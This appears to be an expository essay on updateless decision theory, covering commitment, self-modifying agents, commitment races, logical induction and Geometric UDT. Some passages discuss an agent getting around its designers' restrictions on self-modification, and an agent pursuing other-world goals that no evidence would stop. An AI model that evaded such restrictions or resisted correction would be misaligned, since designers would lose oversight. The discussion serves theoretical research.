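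A reader suggested that an agent could also make a partial commitment by ignoring a fact with a certain probability, and Soto agreed that the account could include this. In the coin case, that probability is *q*. If Omega requires *q* to be 0.95, the ideal commitment is to ignore the coin exactly 95% of the time, which earns 25 cents more than always ignoring it.

The same reader described a provisional commitment, under which an agent normally ignores a fact but can sometimes do a long calculation to decide whether to release itself. Others might then be unable to tell whether the agent was committed without doing much of that calculation themselves. This could suit an agent that wants to be unpredictable, but it would be a poor choice for one that wants Omega to recognise its commitment and pay.

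#### A slow adviser and a fast agent

Soto thinks real agents come closest to updatelessness when a small part that learns slowly recommends policies to a larger part that learns quickly. If the small part recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, the agent will keep paying for a long time, whatever the larger part has learned about the coin. Eventually the small part may learn enough to change its recommendation. Soto expects that any problem this arrangement can't solve has no solution, because an agent can't both use a piece of information and get the benefits of ignoring it.

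Another reader replied that the agent can know a fact and still choose its policy without using that fact, then apply the policy to it straight away. The way it chooses the policy should be simple enough for other agents to follow, because they will cooperate only if they can see how the policy depends on what they do. The danger is that the larger part of the agent will stop following the policy once it has learned more, which is again a limit on *T*(π).

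### People

People can't rewrite their brains, so they can influence *q* but not set it. They can raise it with deposits, public promises and habits. *Pre-Commitment* points out that deciding in advance to work on an assignment tomorrow gives someone an extra reason to do it, because they want to keep their commitments to themselves.

This ordinary kind of self-control is a puzzle for decision theory. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* observes that the standard framework suggests people will always give in to temptation, and so doesn't explain how they ever resist. The chapter explains this with team reasoning, in which members of a group ask what the group should do instead of what each should do alone. Someone who reasons this way treats their earlier and later selves as one team.

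The proposal to recast UDT and its relatives as a theory of commitment similarly appeals to loyalty. Under this proposal, people would make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Anyone who keeps this commitment will act much as UDT recommends, without having to believe that each action is rational when the time comes. Keeping it means cooperating with one's past self, much as one might stay loyal to a friend.

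One of the proposal's examples is Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in the desert with no money, and Omega will drive you to the city only if it predicts that you will pay $1,000 when you get there. Once you reach the cash machine, paying gains you nothing. If you have made the general commitment, you pay anyway, and Omega rescued you because it predicted that you would.

One objection to this comes from Levy, who considers it close to nonsense to say that anyone has a moral duty to keep a promise to their past self, especially when that self wanted something they have since received. Breaking the promise hurts nobody. The objection is compatible with the proposal, which describes a change in a person's psychology, not a duty. But someone who finds Levy's argument convincing at the cash machine will keep the $1,000, and a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and left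 them in the desert.

Wyeth is more cautious, arguing that people can't commit themselves to UDT once and for all and so have to take seriously the chance that they will be tempted to defect later. Wyeth also thinks the world contains essentially no problems like Newcomb's, and that people have lost little by not being updateless, except perhaps those who are bad at lying about what they would do. Wyeth therefore considers EDT an excellent approximation in practice. For anyone who wants to adopt UDT anyway, Wyeth recommends judging policies by a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know when they decide. The general commitment can work the same way, since people would start now and wouldn't have to honour plans from before they knew anything about the world.

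The hardest test of a person's loyalty to their past self is William MacAskill's example Bomb. In the commitment proposal's version, you must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if Omega predicted that you would take it even on seeing a bomb inside. Otherwise it contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. Omega is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box.

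Beforehand, the best policy is to take the left-hand box, since this almost always lets you avoid both burning to death and cleaning up glitter. The exception is if burning to death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. Under the proposal, someone who has made the general commitment should now take the bomb, but whether anyone could is an empirical question. Most people surely couldn't, however sincerely they had promised, and Omega's prediction depends on what they would do, not on what they promised. If they try to adopt the best policy, they therefore find a bomb in the left-hand box, change their minds and spend several hours cleaning up glitter.

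## Whether to build an agent that is updateless from the start

People hear about UDT as adults, and even then they can only partly adopt it. But the designer of an artificial agent could make it follow UDT from the moment it starts running. Some supporters of UDT think designers should do this, because a capable agent would become updateless anyway. Wyeth accepts part of their argument but thinks the resulting agent would be stuck with any mistakes in its initial beliefs.

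### From self-modification to UDT

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable agent that can rewrite itself will make itself updateless about its future decisions.
2. If a decision theory leads agents to replace it, something is wrong with the theory.
3. An agent that follows UDT has no need to replace it, because it already keeps every commitment it would have wanted to make.
4. Designers should therefore build the agent to follow UDT at once, instead of building one that updates and waiting for it to stop.

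Omega's coin game, which rewards agents that would turn down $10, illustrates the first step. An EDT agent that learns about the game before the toss predicts that it would take the $10, so it rewrites itself to refuse. From then on, it plays this game as UDT recommends.

The third step was still a conjecture in 2024, when Demski knew of no theorem to support it. In 2025, Demski and colleagues proved versions of it under strong assumptions about what the agent knows about itself.

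### Only future decisions

Wyeth agrees that capable agents would edit themselves in this way, but only for decisions that are still open. Suppose the agent learns that the coin landed tails before it hears about Omega's bargain. Rewriting itself to refuse would then cost it $10 and gain it nothing. It has no reason to commit itself as if it didn't know how the coin landed.

An agent that rewrites itself judges policies by the beliefs it holds when it makes the edit, whereas an agent built to follow UDT judges them by the beliefs it started with. Suppose the garden robot works for ten years and then commits itself to a policy. It can base that policy on everything it has learned about gardens, weather and people. If its designers had made it updateless from the start, its policy would depend on a prior from before it knew that gardens existed. This is a reason to let an agent learn first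 and commit later.

A supporter of UDT can correctly answer that an earlier commitment covers more bargains. Those extra bargains are worth having according to the agent's initial beliefs, but its designers may not share those beliefs.

### Paying for worlds that don't exist

Designers build a machine for one particular universe and already know a good deal about it. A UDT agent, however, usually starts with a very broad prior, such as AIXI's, and chooses the policy that does best on average across all computable worlds. It may keep giving things up in the real world for the sake of other worlds, long after it is clear which world is real. Wyeth compares this to a tax.

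Demski defends UDT but describes the same problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). In an imaginary Lizard World, lizards admire updateful behaviour and reward any agent that would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Demski gives Lizard World and Earth equal odds, but a small chance of lizards can be enough. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1%, the lizards pay $1,000,000, and an agent on Earth will play Nesov's original game, where a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 before the toss. Paying is then worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. A UDT agent with this prior therefore refuses to pay on Earth, although it can see that it is not in Lizard World, and so rejects the bargain that is supposed to show UDT's advantage.

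An ordinary Bayesian learner would soon stop taking the lizards into account, but a UDT agent never does. Wyeth expects most UDT agents to fail early. One that can edit its own code before it understands what it is doing will usually damage itself, and an agent that tries to do well in every possible universe is unlikely to be the most successful in ours. If a UDT agent's prior happened to be good enough for it to become powerful, Wyeth thinks that would be worse for its designers than an early failure. The agent would use our universe's resources for the sake of worlds they don't care about, and no evidence would persuade it to stop.

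Wyeth partly blames the theory of universal agents such as AIXI for encouraging people to think about averages over all environments. Much of Hutter's own work instead looks for agents that eventually perform well in whichever environment is real. Wyeth thinks this is the right aim, even if some of the agents fail along the way.

The usual defence of UDT is that an agent has nothing better to judge by than its own prior, and that UDT departs from the best action in the agent's actual situation only when the prior contains a good reason to. Demski replies that a reason found in the prior is not always a good one. This difference doesn't show up in textbook problems because they stipulate that the prior is accurate, for instance that the coin really is fair. The defence may satisfy the agent, but its designers can judge by their own beliefs instead of the prior they plan to give it.

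The designers could instead try to give the agent their own beliefs, so that it would make only the sacrifices they would make themselves. Wyeth doubts that this would work, because the agent's prior would have to be almost identical to theirs and no fully specified objective prior exists for both to share.

### Distrust as a normal condition

Wyeth also rejects the idea that a theory must be defective if agents want to replace it. An embedded agent can't fully trust its later selves, so wanting to bind them may be sensible.

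This argument is persuasive when the danger is a hardware fault. The EDT agent facing Omega's coin has a different reason to distrust itself. It foresees that it will take the $10 even if its hardware works perfectly, because that is the right choice under EDT. Designers can't prevent all faults, but they do choose the agent's decision theory, so some of the original criticism still applies.

Wyeth suggests two ways to keep an agent learning until it knows roughly what its designers know. One is to withhold the ability to self-modify until then. The agent would edit itself if it could, which some researchers find ugly, but Wyeth thinks this is acceptable for a limited time. Designers probably wouldn't want even a well-meaning agent to change its code at that stage. But the restriction has to work best just before it ends, when the agent is most capable of getting around it.

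The other way is to design an agent that initially doesn't want to modify itself. It might follow UDT with a prior chosen to make it very cautious about self-modification, or it might trust only its designers to change its code. Wyeth thinks this could be easier in practice than in theory. Promising edits may take a lot of computation to find, so an agent with limited computing power would seldom find one.

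### Son of EDT

Another possibility is to start with EDT and let it choose the agent's policy. Researchers call the result Son of EDT, because it is what an EDT agent would turn itself into. Wyeth examines it in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. The choice at time *t* can be written as

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}E[u\mid h_t,\ \text{the agent follows }\pi\text{ from now on}]$$

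where *h* is everything the agent has observed so far. UDT 1.1 makes a similar choice without using *h*.

If the agent hears about Omega's coin before the toss, it commits to refusing the $10. If it expects to face Newcomb's problem, it commits to taking one box. But if it first thinks about the coin after seeing tails, it takes the $10. Wyeth thinks it reasonable to ask an agent to handle only the problems it foresaw. He expects Son of EDT to behave about as sensibly as UDT except in matters connected with its own creation.

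When it is created, though, the agent has observed nothing, so *h* is empty and the agent has only its prior. An EDT agent that can edit itself freely might lock itself into a policy at its first step, when it is as ignorant as a new UDT agent. It may instead have to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any point in editing itself, and it could then use that mathematics to choose a better policy, but nothing guarantees this. Wyeth compares this to handing a newborn agent a screwdriver, which is unsafe under any decision theory unless someone can undo the damage and restart the agent.

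Since EDT doesn't tile, the agent might also edit itself many times and end up with a policy nobody understands. Wyeth hopes researchers could still analyse how the agent behaves in the situations that matter most, and accepts that there may be no single tidy theory of rational agents.

Wyeth also points out that people debating how to build an agent are using everything they know to choose its policy, much as Son of EDT would. This seems right, and it makes it hard to see why designers should begin by discarding their own knowledge. But it doesn't settle which theory they should install, because a newly switched-on agent lacks the knowledge that makes the designers' reasoning safe.

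### How far back the prior should go

After a week of discussions with supporters of UDT, Wyeth found that they disagree about which moment's beliefs an agent should use. On the strictest view, the agent should use beliefs from before it existed, because someone may have studied its design when deciding whether to build it. It would then have to choose its policy knowing only what reasoning alone can establish.

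A milder proposal is to make the agent updateless from shortly after its creation, once it knows some basic facts about the universe. But the agent could just make its commitments then. Wyeth suggests that it might not, because it can't think through every possible commitment at once and needs to honour some retrospectively, when it realises they would have been valuable. On this reading, UDT is partly a theory for agents with limited computing power.

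An updateless agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. If it should act on its early beliefs about coins, it seems consistent for it to act on its early beliefs about mathematics too, as agents do in Wei Dai's theory. Wyeth objects that the agent could then follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

Demski tests these intuitions with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses one coin, which lands tails, and asks for $100 every week from then on. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after tails. Under the prior, the hundredth payment has the same positive expected value as the first, so UDT keeps paying. After a hundred weeks, the agent has given away $10,000 because of a single toss whose result it knew from the start. Demski expects many people who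 would pay once to feel foolish by then, and to feel even more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

One reader of Soto's work proposed a compromise in which the agent uses the results of its calculations but remains updateless about its observations. It would still pay Omega when the bet was on a coin flip, but not when it was on a digit of pi that the agent had already worked out. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that philosophers have long doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of knowledge, and that other agents might exploit an agent that drew one. The reader thought the line was clear enough for an agent with a defined observation channel, but an embedded agent has no clearly defined channels. If the garden robot reads a digit of pi from a pocket calculator, it is hard to say whether the robot has made an observation or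 used extra hardware to think.

### Delegating to a self that knows more mathematics

Scott Garrabrant argued in October 2017 that being updateless about mathematics is a problem of delegation. In the idealised models, if an agent will learn only from observations, its earliest self can work out a response to every possible observation in advance, and its later selves only have to look up the right one.

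An agent that also learns mathematics will later know theorems its earliest self could not have anticipated. The earliest self can't list a response to each of them, so it has to hand control to a complicated, more capable program. This puts it in much the same position as a person who builds a machine more intelligent than any human. Garrabrant concludes that the agent needs a single centre of control that is simple enough for its early self to understand and that its much more powerful later self will continue to serve.

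#### Using early prices as a prior

Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, could serve as the agent's centre of control. *Math for AI safety* explains it as a market in which statements trade like stocks, and each statement's price on a given day is its probability. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more theorems. The traders are simple programs, and the prices must prevent any of them from making unlimited profits at limited risk. If the market has no time to work out distant binary digits of pi, it will eventually price claims about them at about one half.

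An agent could use an early day's prices to choose a policy for its later, better-informed self. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a version of this. Early prices still treat the digit as uncertain, so they can reflect the value of paying Omega. But someone has to choose the day. If it is very early, the prices are almost arbitrary, and if it is too late, they already reflect the digit's actual value. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes policy selection as only partially updateless and questions whether full updatelessness is achievable.

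Researchers also tried to obtain a more ignorant prior by running the market without any theorems as input. *Universal Inductors* presented this variant as a promising basis for a version of UDT that is updateless about mathematics. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the method fails because it gives more probability to sequences that a short program can produce, and a short program can produce the digits of pi. A sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer description, so it gets much less probability. The prior therefore favours the true digit even without theorems about pi, and the agent can't treat the other digit as a real possibility.

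In September 2026 the researcher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez raised a more practical difficulty. A logical inductor must protect itself against every possible trader, so the standard algorithm must eventually run them all. A computer could do this in principle, but far too slowly to be useful. Vazquez Nuñez suggests requiring protection only against simple traders. The order in which the algorithm introduces traders also matters, and Garrabrant had found that some orders make an agent fail the five-and-ten problem. Vazquez Nuñez interprets the order as something like a built-in preference. An updateless agent would be especially sensitive to the order, because the first traders have the most influence on early prices, which would govern the agent's policy.

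### Learning and bargaining power

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that agents face a basic trade-off between learning and strategy. An agent that learns more can respond better to its situation, but if others can predict its response, they can exploit it.

The game of Chicken is the standard example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) gives a driver −10 for a crash, −1 for swerving when the other goes straight, and 0 for going straight when the other swerves. A driver who watches the other car and reacts can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who foresees this will go straight, so the reacting driver gets −1. A driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 0 against an opponent who reacts, but if both drivers commit, they crash and each gets −10.

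*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the result as a race in which the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. This gives agents a reason to commit before thinking carefully. Even thinking about the opponent can be risky, because a driver who works out that the other has committed will want to swerve.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the choice of how updateless to be by learning everything first and then deciding what information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is still being updateless. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness or easily avoid commitment races.

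Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness, because an updateless agent doesn't refuse to learn or fear information. It responds to news as its past self would have wanted. What it learns can't disrupt its coordination with the selves it would have been in other circumstances, so it should never need to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent punishes it for knowing things.

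Soto agreed with this description and restated the problem. An updateless agent can learn anything, but it must use its prior to decide in advance which information may affect its actions. No rule makes this decision well for every prior. Two agents with different priors may each decide to ignore the other's commitment, and then crash. Yudkowsky is right that a UDT agent never expects, by its own prior, to lose from learning more, but Soto is worried about agents whose priors are wrong or incompatible. They still disagree largely about whether very intelligent agents would have compatible priors. Soto had seen no convincing argument that they would.

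Another reader suggested that an agent shouldn't always give way to a driver who has committed, but should keep going just often enough that the bully would have done better by cooperating. If both drivers have the payoffs above, they could toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each would get −0.5 on average. A bully whose opponent keeps going with probability *r* gets −10*r* on average, which is worse than −0.5 if *r* is above 5%. Keeping going at about that rate also lowers the opponent's own average from −1 to about −1.45. Soto replied that the bully might have a different idea of fairness and punish this response in turn.

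Some researchers look for ways to limit the damage instead. *Math for AI safety* describes Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on whether people who send agents to play a game for them can change the agents' options and incentives so that nobody does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. Soto mentions this idea as one that an inexperienced agent could probably learn safely. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents avoid simulating each other until they have committed. Its author soon reported a possibly fatal flaw, but still thought the method could stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

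### What remains after an agent updates

Nesov, whose example made updatelessness famous, thinks discussions of UDT give it too much attention. Suppose the outcome is

$$W=C(A(O))$$

where *O* is the process that produces the observation, *A* is the agent's program, and *C* is everything that the world then does with the agent's answer. An updateful agent reads the value of *O* and stops considering what else it might have been. But *C* may contain other copies of the agent, or a predictor that runs its program. The agent still has to work out what depends on its answer, just as it did before it read *O*. In Nesov's view, UDT is mainly about this kind of influence between algorithms, and not updating is a smaller part of it.

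Nesov adds that agents in these problems are never completely updateless, since they already know the rules of the game. This weakens the case for going back to total ignorance. It also means Son of EDT wouldn't escape the hardest questions about UDT, because it too has to estimate what follows from policies its code won't produce.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues propose a way for an agent to keep its commitments and still correct a prior that left out a possibility it was unaware of. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores any new possibility that occurs to it and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under this revised prior. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian learner, it doesn't change its probabilities in response to evidence about which possibility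 is real.

They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice believes the other driver predicts her perfectly. She plans always to keep going, expecting the other driver to foresee this and swerve. But the other car keeps coming, and she realises for the first time that its driver may be crazy and keep going whatever she does. Let *p* be the probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy driver at the start. A policy of always keeping going is worth −10*p*, and a policy of swerving when the other driver keeps going is worth −1. The open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *p* is above 10%. If she decides she should have given the two kinds of driver equal probability, always keeping going is worth −5, so swerving is much better.

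A sane driver could exploit this by deliberately driving straight on, so that Alice thinks of a crazy driver and swerves. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made the sane driver swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues define a second version of their theory, in which an agent keeps its policy whenever changing it would make the agent exploitable in this way. In general, an agent can't both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They prefer the version that follows the best policy, because an agent using the other may crash into a crazy driver to avoid being fooled by a sane one. They leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded, which it might do if other agents found a closed-minded policy easier to predict.

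#### Learning which prior to use

Demski extends the idea to agents that have thought of all the possibilities but gave them bad probabilities. One suggestion, called Eventual Learning, is that an agent should follow UDT using beliefs that lag behind its current ones but eventually take in every observation. For example, the agent might use the beliefs it had at half its present age. If the repeated coin lands when the agent is ten weeks old, the agent will keep paying until it is about twenty weeks old. Demski doesn't insist on this rule, and a strict defender of UDT can object that such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it never stopped paying.

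Demski answers with another thought experiment, in which designers know exactly what people value and can build a working UDT agent, so they only have to choose its prior. They want to use humanity's own prior but have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. A sufficiently intelligent machine could find out which candidate is right, and hardly anyone would want it to stay updateless about this and compromise between the two forever. Demski thinks the same reasoning applies to people, since they are also unsure which prior they should use.

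The argument is a strong case for updating on at least one question, but it leaves open where updating should stop. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the researchers behind open-minded updatelessness explained that in their original proposal, the agent would revise its prior only when it became aware of new possibilities or reached better principles for setting priors. Demski's rule also lets ordinary evidence change the prior, which protects the agent better against lizards but gives up more of the benefits of being updateless.

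### Geometric UDT

Demski later made a more exact proposal in *Geometric UDT*. Suppose a powerful machine knows that people value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and can soon find out which. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The table gives each policy's expected value by the machine's prior:

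| Policy | If only the real world counts | If both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, UDT recommends finding out what people value and making that. The second case involves what the researcher Diffractor calls nosy neighbours, values that also concern what happens in worlds other than the real one. If people value puppies in this way, they also want the machine to make puppies in the world where people value rainbows. A machine following UDT then always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies.

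Geometric UDT treats each hypothesis about human values as a party in a negotiation. If they can't agree, the machine does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\prod_i\big(E[u\mid H_i,\pi]-E[u\mid H_i,\pi_{\text{updateful}}]\big)$$

where *H* is a hypothesis and each bracket is what that hypothesis gains compared with the updateful policy. This product is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. No hypothesis may do worse than it would under the updateful policy. One reader pointed out that this has to be an explicit condition, because two losses multiplied together give a positive number. In the example, making nothing at all would cost one hypothesis 90 and the other 100, and the product would be 9,000.

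Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, so the rule excludes it. In this example neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, and the machine can do no better than its fallback. But if puppies were worth 135 in the rainbow world and rainbows 150 in the puppy world, the machine could make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, and the two hypotheses would gain 45 and 50. The chosen policy is still optimal under some prior, so Demski regards the machine as a UDT agent that uses a fair prior in place of its honest one.

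Another reader thought that always making rainbows was correct, because if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, the machine might as well make whatever is easier to produce. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds represented what people want and not uncertainty about it. In the case of uncertainty, Demski argued, we know Geometric UDT will serve our true values better, whichever they are. This is true only in comparison with an updateful machine, which Geometric UDT never does worse than. If people really value rainbows, always making rainbows would give them 200, while the negotiated policy gives them 100. In exchange, the negotiated policy protects them from losing everything if they really value puppies.

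The method also has trouble when two hypotheses about people's values are exactly opposed. A policy can't do better under one without doing worse under the other, so at least one factor in the product is always zero. The rule then can't distinguish the updateful fallback from a policy that is better under all the other hypotheses. In a very broad set, every hypothesis might have an opposite, and no policy would improve on the fallback under all of them. Demski suggests restricting the bargaining to a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values. The designers would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out before the machine had learned anything about the people it was meant to serve.
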